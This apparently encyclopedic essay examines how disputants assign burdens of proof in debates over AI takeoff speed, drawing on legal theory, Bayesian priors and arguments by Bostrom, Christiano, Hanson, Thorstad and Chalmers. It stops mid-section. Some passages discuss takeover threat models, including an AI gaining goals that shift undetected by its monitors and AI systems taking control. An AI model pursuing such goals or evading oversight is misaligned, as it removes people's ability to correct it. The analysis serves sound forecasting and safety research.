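# Burdens of Proof in Disputes over AI Takeoff Speed

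## What takeoff speed and burden of proof mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have disagreed since the 2000s about how long it would last. Some expect a gradual takeoff, which would take years and have large visible effects before the most powerful systems exist. Others expect a fast takeoff, lasting perhaps days to months, which would be over before society could adjust. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and its ability grows at an accelerating rate. The statistician I. J. Good set out this idea in 1965.

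Because the evidence is indirect, people in this dispute often argue first about which outcome to assume until someone shows otherwise. They are arguing about who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply arguments or evidence. Until someone meets that duty, the other side's claim stands as the default. Some disputants treat gradual change as the default, and some treat runaway feedback that way. Others would drop burdens of proof and state probabilities instead, or would assign the burden according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Some of the disagreement arises because neither "takeoff speed" nor "burden of proof" has a single agreed meaning.

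### Two measures of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff by the clock. The measure is the time between the first AI with human-level ability and the first superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives the simple equation behind these categories:

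Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI itself supplies more and more of that effort while recalcitrance stays constant, improvement speeds up.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes more than 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history. More generally, the test is whether output doubles over 4n years before it doubles over n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year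 doubling* (2020) lists only two apparent exceptions in the historical estimates, both before 3000 BC.

The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how abrupt a takeoff can be and still count as slow. In the example, AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Over four years AI output grows from about 1% of human output to 100% of it, which, with a little ordinary growth in human output, doubles the total. A year later AI produces three times as much as people do, and the total has doubled again. Tripling every year is therefore about the boundary. If AI output grew tenfold each year, a one-year doubling of total output would come before a four-year doubling.

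The same events can count as a fast takeoff by one measure and a slow takeoff by the other. The invented timeline below sets world output at 100 in January 2040.

| Date | World output | State of AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2040 | 100 | AI does a modest share of office and laboratory work |
| January 2042 | 140 | Most firms depend on AI that people direct |
| January 2044 | 205 | AI does most cognitive work but needs people for the hardest parts |
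| 1 March 2045 | 270 | One system matches people at every cognitive task |
| 5 March 2045 | 270 | Its successor is far beyond them |
| January 2046 | 600 | New technology spreads through the economy |

This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure, because it took four days, but slow by Christiano's, because output doubled between 2040 and 2044, well before it doubled in any single year. Most of what counts under Christiano's test happened before the period Bostrom measures.

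The mismatch can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose that AI reaches human level in 2040 and superintelligence in 2045, but its developers keep the systems in-house, so the world economy grows at 3% a year until their release and then doubles within twelve months. That takeoff is moderate by calendar time and fast by the economic test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point to this possibility of rapid gains inside laboratories before deployment in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They distinguish takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities change the economy. The distinction is useful because expecting slow diffusion does not commit a person to any view of how quickly capabilities will improve.

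The word "slow" is also ambiguous. A five-year takeoff is slow for many people who follow Christiano but moderate for anyone who follows Bostrom. Other researchers use neither scale. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measure starts well before human-level AI, so it covers much of the period that Bostrom's leaves out.

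### Speed and arrival date

The speed of a takeoff is separate from when it begins. One person may expect human-level AI in 2028 and AI far beyond that level ten years later. Another may not expect human-level AI until 2070, but then expect a takeoff of one week.

Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that different expectations about takeoff speed now explain much of the disagreement about AI risk. Cotra notes that even many sceptics expect what they call artificial general intelligence within five or ten years, but they disagree with the worried camp about what happens next. Cotra measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. In the classic fast view, a feedback loop accelerates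 AI research for some months, and the resulting system then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technology that people would have needed centuries to develop. In the so-called slow view, the feedback loop has to wait for the automation of factories and chip production, and the same transformation takes a few years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster research or a continuation of the present pace.

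Arrival date and speed are not fully independent, though. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to start later. Cotra also notes that the shortest forecasts often use a mild definition of general intelligence, which makes the takeoff look longer because it is measured from a weaker system. Christiano's test also links the two. If AI capable of doubling world output in a year were three years away, a full four-year doubling could finish first only if it had already begun. A forecaster who moves the arrival date closer may therefore have to call the takeoff fast by that test, even if their view of how AI improves itself hasn't changed.

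### Burden of proof in court and in rhetoric

The legal term "burden of proof" is centuries older than the AI debate. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the US Supreme Court called it one of the "slipperiest" legal terms. Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a reference text for judges, quotes that remark at the outset. The term is still confusing because it covers two duties.

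One part of the burden of proof is the burden of production, the duty to offer evidence. A party who fails to meet it can lose the issue before a jury considers it. The bar is fairly low. According to New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, the party must offer enough evidence that a rational factfinder could decide in its favour, with every reasonable inference going its way. The other part, the burden of persuasion, determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced at the end. The burden of production can pass back and forth several times in a trial, while the burden of persuasion generally stays with the plaintiff. There are exceptions; in Michigan, for example, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it.

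A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how much evidence a party needs. American courts use three main standards. Under the preponderance of the evidence standard, the evidence for a fact must only outweigh the evidence against it. Clear and convincing evidence must produce a firm belief that the fact is true. For a criminal conviction, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

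Much of this carries over to disputes over takeoff speed. A person who describes a plausible way for AI to speed up its own development has probably met a burden of production on fast takeoff, because opponents now have an argument to answer. Whether the argument should persuade anyone depends on the standard of proof, and the disputants have never agreed on one. The argument might show that a fast takeoff is more likely than not but still fall far short of proving it beyond a reasonable doubt.

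The classic treatment of burden of proof outside the courts is in *Elements of Rhetoric*, by Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. Whately defined a presumption in favour of a claim as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it. He was explicit that this does not mean the claim is probably true. The law presumes a prisoner innocent only in the sense that the accusers have to make their case. Most prisoners brought to trial may well be guilty, and the court does not take innocence for granted, or it would have to release the prisoner at once.

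Whately held that there is a presumption in favour of existing institutions, because change is not good in itself, and a presumption against any opinion contrary to the prevailing one. He compared the side that holds a presumption to troops in a fortress, who can win by repelling attacks but may lose if they march out to fight in the open. One presumption can rebut another, however. A person who proposes to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. Whately also allowed that the presumption can lie on different sides for different people. In a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, each may keep their view until given a reason to change it. Two groups of AI researchers with opposite defaults are in a similar position, and each can feel that the other is making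 the strange claim.

In court, a judge can say where the burden of proof lies. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, recount the logician Alfred Sidgwick's 1884 objection to Whately's approach, which was that ordinary argument has no such authority, and the only penalty for misplacing the burden is that the claim goes untested and the audience stays unconvinced. Godden and Walton also complain that Whately left it to common sense to identify presumptions and to decide which of two should prevail. Both criticisms apply strongly to the takeoff debate, because it has no judge and the two sides do not share common sense about machines far more capable than people.

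### Burdens on belief, on speech and on action

The sentence "the burden of proof is on those who predict a fast takeoff" can mean three things. As a claim about belief, it means that a reasonable person should begin by thinking a fast takeoff unlikely. As a claim about speech, it means that those who predict one should give their argument before anyone else has to reply. As a claim about action, it means that AI companies may carry on until someone has shown a fast takeoff to be a serious danger. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, though they are easy to confuse.

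A burden on belief concerns the prior, the probability that a person gives a claim before counting the evidence in question. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, treat what they call the evidential burden this way. People who believe aliens have visited Earth carry the burden because, given what astronomers know about interstellar distances, such visits were very improbable to begin with. Pigliucci and Boudry reject the common rule that the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim, since rewording can turn a positive claim into a negative one ("There will be a fast takeoff" becomes "there will not be years of warning"). They want priors to come from shared background knowledge, which in practice means agreement among the relevant experts. This works well for alien visits but helps much less with advanced AI, where,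 as Sarma and colleagues report, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

A burden on speech is a rule about who must respond next, similar to the burden of production in law. It can shift back and forth many times without anyone changing their probabilities. If a critic objects that a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, the person defending the explosion hypothesis must respond, whether the critic thinks an explosion has a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish such local burdens, which apply to single steps of an argument, from the global burden, which applies to its conclusion. A defender can fail to meet a local burden and still be able to support the conclusion.

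A burden on action determines who may proceed while the question is open. Pigliucci and Boudry use the term "prudential burden" for cases where one mistake is much worse than the other. Their examples include smoke alarms, which people accept even though burnt toast sometimes sets them off, and criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. They add that probabilities still matter, and that a precautionary rule that ignores them can paralyse policy. Someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 5% chance can still think a laboratory should have to show that its next system is safe, just as someone who doubts that a gun is loaded can insist on checking.

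### How the prior sets the size of the burden

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the burden on belief exact. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

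The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it does not change the odds.

Suppose two people want to know how much evidence it would take to make a fast takeoff as likely as not. Even odds are 1 to 1. One of them starts at 1%, or 1 to 99, and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. The other starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, and needs a ratio of only 9. If they demand more than even odds, both figures rise in proportion:

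| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,881 |
| 10% | 9 | 171 |
| 50% | 1 | 19 |

If both people then see the same evidence, and agree that it favors a fast takeoff with a likelihood ratio of 20, the one who began at 10% ends at 69%, and the one who began at 1% ends at about 17%. The first will say that the case for a fast takeoff has met its burden, and the second will say that it falls far short. Their disagreement comes from their priors, so they will probably make more progress by asking each other how they arrived at 10% and 1% than by arguing over who has to prove what.

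A prior also differs from a default. If nobody produces any evidence, a default against a fast takeoff stands, and a fast takeoff is treated as false. Someone with a 10% prior on a fast takeoff would instead continue to give it a 10% chance.

Much of the dispute over burdens is of this kind, but some of it would remain even if everyone agreed on priors. In *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, the philosopher of science Laudan (2013) argued that the presumption of innocence is not a claim about how probable guilt is. Roughly 80% of American defendants who go to trial are convicted, so a juror who knew this could hardly start out sincerely believing that the accused is innocent. A standard instruction also has jurors presume innocence throughout their deliberations until they are satisfied of guilt, which would be absurd as a description of belief, since belief should shift gradually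 as evidence comes in. Laudan instead takes the presumption to require jurors to acknowledge that they have so far seen no proof of guilt.

One can resist this and still keep the distinction. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) describes a judge's whole task in terms of probability, but still separates the judge's prior credence in guilt from the threshold of credence needed to find the defendant guilty. The aim is to minimise the expected cost of injustice. Two judges could have the same prior but different thresholds.

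The same can happen over AI. Two people might agree on all the evidence and both put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10%. One thinks developers may continue until a fast takeoff looks likely, while the other thinks they should stop until they can show that it is very unlikely. Further evidence might settle the matter by moving both of them close to 0% or 100%. Otherwise, they will have to argue about how bad it would be to stop unnecessarily or to continue into a fast takeoff.

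## The view that gradual change is the default

People who treat a gradual takeoff as the default mostly do so because technologies tend to improve in small steps and growth that starts fast tends to slow down. On this view, anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI has to explain why AI would be an exception. But defenders of this view mean different things by a jump, and they would ask for very different amounts of evidence.

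### Explosive growth as an extraordinary claim

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the case in most detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI agents will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human level, but he has doubts about the growth that is supposed to follow.

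The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow a great deal. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

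World population shows why Thorstad distrusts such curves. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted an infinite population by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. So supporters have to show both that AI is improving explosively now and that the growth would last through many orders of magnitude.

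He gives five reasons to doubt that it would. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low prior probability, so this is a burden on belief. Showing that explosive growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations suggest it, does not meet that burden. He thinks people should give the hypothesis low credence until someone meets it. The prior is low largely because growth so often runs into obstacles, and the other four reasons describe those obstacles. A reader who lowers their credence because the hypothesis is extraordinary, and again for each obstacle, may be counting some of the evidence twice.

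Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy catches come first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry put in far more labour and capital, while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. But the chip figures can also be used to support the opposing view, since chips kept improving exponentially for more than forty years because effort rose to compensate, and in an intelligence explosion AI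 would supply the extra effort.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle to a fast takeoff. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mining, factories and large amounts of energy, and it seems unlikely that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against a takeoff in days but a weaker one against a takeoff in a year or two, since research at ten times the usual pace would still produce a decade of progress in a year.

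Another argument for gradual change is that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly risks overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad treats the expected end of Moore's law as a lesson for AI. Such limits guarantee that growth stops at some point, but they do not show that it would stop before AI far surpassed people.

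The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

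Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, however. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one against the weaker player. A steady rise in rating points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad reasonably asks supporters of the hypothesis what they mean by intelligence when they claim such large increases, but he also needs to specify a scale for his own argument.

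### The charge against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad places the burden of proof on supporters of the hypothesis and argues that its two leading philosophical defences do not meet it. They justify considering the hypothesis but not accepting it.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to build intelligent machines. If so, each generation of AI could improve on the last by at least as much as before. As evidence, Chalmers cited Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed him to design a computer, when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can accept that the proportionality held then but deny that it would hold through a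 long series of self-improvements. Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. The criticism seems right, because a single early example cannot support a claim about every later generation of machines.

Bostrom's defence is harder to dismiss. It uses the equation in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Suppose that the AI supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. The shape of the growth then depends on what happens to recalcitrance. In this table, intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 unit a year:

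| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Type of growth | Intelligence after 0.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity after one year | 10 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | About 2.5 |
| Rises in proportion | Linear | 1.9 |

Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe ordinary improvements, such as streamlining the first computer emulation of a brain, training a system on more data, or running it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI might improve rapidly once it relied mainly on general reasoning. Thorstad objects that these two suggestions restate the hypothesis without adding evidence for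 it.

Bostrom also argued from history. He supposed that roughly constant human effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, approximately in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity, the case in the top row of the table. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold, and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

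The eighteenfold rise in effort is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort per unit gained. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold, so a doubling at the end of the period added about three million times as much capacity as one at the start. Hardware recalcitrance therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000, though not quite as much as Bostrom assumed.

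The remaining claim, that intelligence lags far behind hardware, raises the problem of scale again. Without an agreed way to measure intelligence, nobody can show whether its recalcitrance has been rising or falling, so the side with the burden of proof loses the point. Thorstad concludes that nobody should currently place substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis. A reader who started with a different default could conclude from the same evidence that Thorstad has not refuted it.

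### Small innovations and stacked assumptions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued against sudden takeoffs since the late 2000s, when he debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI. They used the name "foom" for the disputed scenario, in which a single AI project, hardly noticed by the rest of the world, improves so quickly that it takes over before anyone can react.

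Hanson's main objection is that innovation is seldom "lumpy", or concentrated in a few large advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he points out that the most-cited papers in every field account for a relatively small share of citations. He also cites a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest single jumps make up a small part of the overall improvement. Big insights usually need many smaller ones before they work in practice, which smooths the pace of progress. Hanson therefore calls it the "most reasonable default assumption" that AI will progress as computer science and other technologies have. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, seemed to him no lumpier than earlier advances in computing.

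Citations are a rough guide because they count how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine. Unlike most people in this dispute, Hanson did say what would change his mind. He would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, and particularly by evidence that human brains differ from other primates' brains in some important feature of their architecture.

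In the same interview, Hanson predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. AI has since advanced much faster than that forecast implied. This shows that a default drawn from past progress can be badly wrong about pace, though it does not refute what he said about lumps, because progress can be fast without being lumpy.

Hanson later told Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that an ordinary corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts. It can do far more than any individual and can improve itself, yet no firm has taken over the world that way. He argued that investors already look for whatever they can improve most cheaply, so the growth rates we see result from people trying as hard as they can. "You got to overcome my prior here", he said, meaning that someone who predicts a sudden acceleration has to say where a much easier way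 of improving things would come from.

Hanson also described how a small group sometimes comes to a view of the world and its future that differs from most people's and looks unlikely on broad grounds. In his account, the group develops detailed arguments and its own vocabulary, while outsiders only ask whether the basic idea makes sense. Insiders resent this, and they pay more attention to dismissive remarks from famous people than to careful criticism from obscure ones. He compared such groups to people who believe in a conspiracy behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. This pattern explains well why the two sides fail to engage with each other's arguments, but it is poor evidence about who is right, because small groups with correct but unpopular views behave the same way. Hanania said in the interview that fears about AI have persuaded many intelligent people who do not fall for other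 predictions of doom.

Hanson made the argument more specific in Quillette's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). Very lumpy advances are rare, he wrote, and so are technologies that improve a wide range of abilities, and so are powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Foom needs all of these at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 10% chance and that they are independent. The chance of getting all three is then:

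0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The features may not be independent, though. A breakthrough in automating AI research would probably be both a large jump and a broad one, because better AI is useful for so many tasks. The project that made it would also have strong reasons to keep it secret. Suppose that a very lumpy advance still has a 10% chance, but that it has a 50% chance of being broad if it occurs, and that a broad and lumpy advance has a 50% chance of staying secret. The chance of all three is now:

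0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

The second estimate is still small, but it is 25 times larger than the first. To make foom as likely as not, the first estimate would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999, while the second would require only 39. The rarity of each feature matters less than how often the features occur together, and Hanson's historical examples provide much more evidence about rarity.

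His own estimate was well below 1%, but it was for a scenario that involves more than a sudden jump. The AI also becomes an agent with goals, those goals change radically as it grows, and its owners fail to notice despite heavy testing and monitoring. A person could accept his figure and still think a fast takeoff is quite likely. For example, several companies might go through one together, in which case no single project would have to keep a secret or outpace the rest of the world.

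### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Christiano's argument needs fewer assumptions about the history of innovation. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the defense of gradualism from Hanson, and his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

The essay's central claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The worse version is easier to build and, if it is nearly as useful, nearly as profitable. When many people are competing for those profits, somebody will build it as soon as they can. Weaker systems would therefore transform the economy before the most powerful ones existed. Despite its name, a slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner.

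Self-improving AI is not obviously an exception to gradual change. Christiano argued that an AI that can improve itself slowly will come before one that can do so quickly. He thought the best counterargument was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains but very different effects on the world. He answered that evolution was never selecting for the ability to make scientific progress, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

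This argument relies on competition, which cannot smooth out progress if hardly anyone is trying to build the technology or if a slightly worse version is useless. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to gradual change. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that the essay defaults to smoothness whenever the evidence is unclear. The objection has some force, since competition makes it likely that a weaker system will come first but does not establish that it will have nearly the same impact.

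Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to the Astral Codex Ten post. Evidence favoring fast takeoff with a likelihood ratio of 2 would bring him to even odds, while someone who started at 1% would need a ratio of 99. Both might say that the burden of proof is on those who predict a fast takeoff, but the second person would require a likelihood ratio about fifty times as large.

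AI could still be dangerous if change is gradual. In a 2018 essay, Christiano warned that a slow takeoff might take only a few years and that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared in advance. Thorstad acknowledges that some newer arguments for catastrophe do not rely on the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks their proponents must do more to show that AI could gain enough power to cause one.

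In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff and reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover is different from a takeoff. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and where a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military.

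Christiano, the best-known gradualist of recent years, takes seriously a future that could count as a fast takeoff by his own definition. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover during the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If that happened, and world output then doubled within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by the test he proposed in 2018, because no four-year doubling of output would have come first.

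### Extraordinary compared with what?

Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on what it is compared with. An economy that doubles every few months would be astonishing compared with recent decades, but less so compared with the whole of history, because growth has sped up a great deal since ancient times. Some long-run estimates even fit a hyperbolic curve.

Hanson, for example, takes the longer view himself. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by one of his critics, quotes him as writing that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition at some point in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. Hanson finds it extraordinary that one project would achieve such rapid growth alone and leave everyone else behind, but he does not find the growth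 itself extraordinary.

Thorstad could reply that economic output is not machine intelligence, and that population growth also eventually stopped accelerating. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the long-run growth curve as proof that an explosion is coming. It does less to justify a very low prior, because the prior depends on how surprising another acceleration would be, and there have already been several. The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound, but disputants cannot use it to set the burden of proof until they agree on which past cases count as ordinary.

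### Sixty years without an explosion

Some critics appeal to the record of AI itself. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. No system has kept improving itself without human direction, and experiments have produced only modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. Humans devised every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that such a long absence justifies a Bayesian update towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe.

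How much to update depends on when the hypothesis predicted an explosion. Good predicted that an explosion would occur if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. No such machine existed between 1965 and 2025, so the absence of an explosion in those years was equally likely whether or not his hypothesis was true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds stay the same.

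Other versions of the hypothesis do lose support from the sixty years without an explosion, but they lose much only if they made an explosion likely in that period. Suppose someone began with a 10% credence in a version that gave a 20% chance of an explosion by 2025, and thought there was no chance of one by then if that version was false. The absence of an explosion has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, so the credence falls to about 8%. If the version had given a 90% chance, the ratio would be 0.1 and the credence would fall to about 1%.

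El Louadi anticipates the reply that AI had not yet reached the necessary threshold. He answers that scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls with more computing power and data, have been smooth over more than six orders of magnitude. But those laws describe what a model gains from given resources. If AI began to do more of the research and make better use of those resources, progress could accelerate without any break in the scaling curve.

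He also reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. The shrinking gains are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because gains on such a test have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

If the threshold reply is right, sixty years without an intelligence explosion are not evidence for or against the hypothesis, and its supporters have to find their evidence elsewhere. Christiano's argument that weak self-improvement should appear before strong self-improvement suggests one place to look. El Louadi's record ends in November 2025. A year later, Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reported Christiano's view that AI itself would accelerate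 further progress. Measuring how much AI contributes to its own development would test both positions much better than counting the years since 1965.

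## The view that runaway feedback is the default

People who treat runaway feedback as the default agree with Christiano that AI will help to build better AI, but they think anyone who expects this feedback to fizzle out should say what would stop it. In its strongest form, the view is only that runaway growth follows from fairly ordinary assumptions about machines and research, so someone can hold it without being sure of a fast takeoff. An objector then has to name a limit and show that it applies early enough to matter.

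### Good's argument from design

Good made the argument in a few lines in 1965, and Chalmers quotes it and spells it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual tasks can design better machines than any person can. If people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

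Good's argument depends largely on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A critic who grants that the machine exists cannot object that it might be poor at engineering, because the definition rules that out. The critic can still argue that each new machine might improve on the last by less, or take longer to develop. Good also compared the machine with individual people, whereas thousands of people work together on new chips and AI systems. A single machine might speed up their work only modestly unless its owners could run many copies of it.

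### Chalmers and "absent defeaters"

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into explicit premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, the argument is:

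1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or an AI+ that does not want a successor. Assuming there are no defeaters works much like a presumption in Whately's sense, since the objector has to give a reason to expect one.

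Chalmers deliberately kept the phrase "absent defeaters" narrow. If a defeater were anything that could prevent an intelligence explosion, the argument would come close to saying only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater. If more intelligent machines turn out to be hardly any better at designing their successors, the third premise is false, and it is up to Chalmers to defend that premise. He accepts this, writing that opponents need to make clear where they think the case fails and proponents need to argue that no such obstacle exists. Using "absent defeaters" to put the whole burden on sceptics therefore goes further than Chalmers did.

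Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and was unimpressed. He complained in a piece for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse provides no way to measure progress from one to the next.

The third premise depends on the claim Thorstad attacked, that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that this does not have to hold forever. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation passes the mark, and the proportionality can fail after that without affecting the argument. But Chalmers also considers a series in which the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Even an endless series of these generations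 ends up only about 21% above the starting point, so an objector who shows that the gains shrink this quickly has answered the argument.

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes little about speed. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, but chose the longer period to be conservative. A gradualist could accept all his premises and still expect a takeoff lasting thirty years.

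### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky tried to establish a default about speed as well. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he described what he called an antiprediction. This is a claim that comes close to an admission of ignorance and sounds startling only because people give too much attention to a small part of the range of possible answers.

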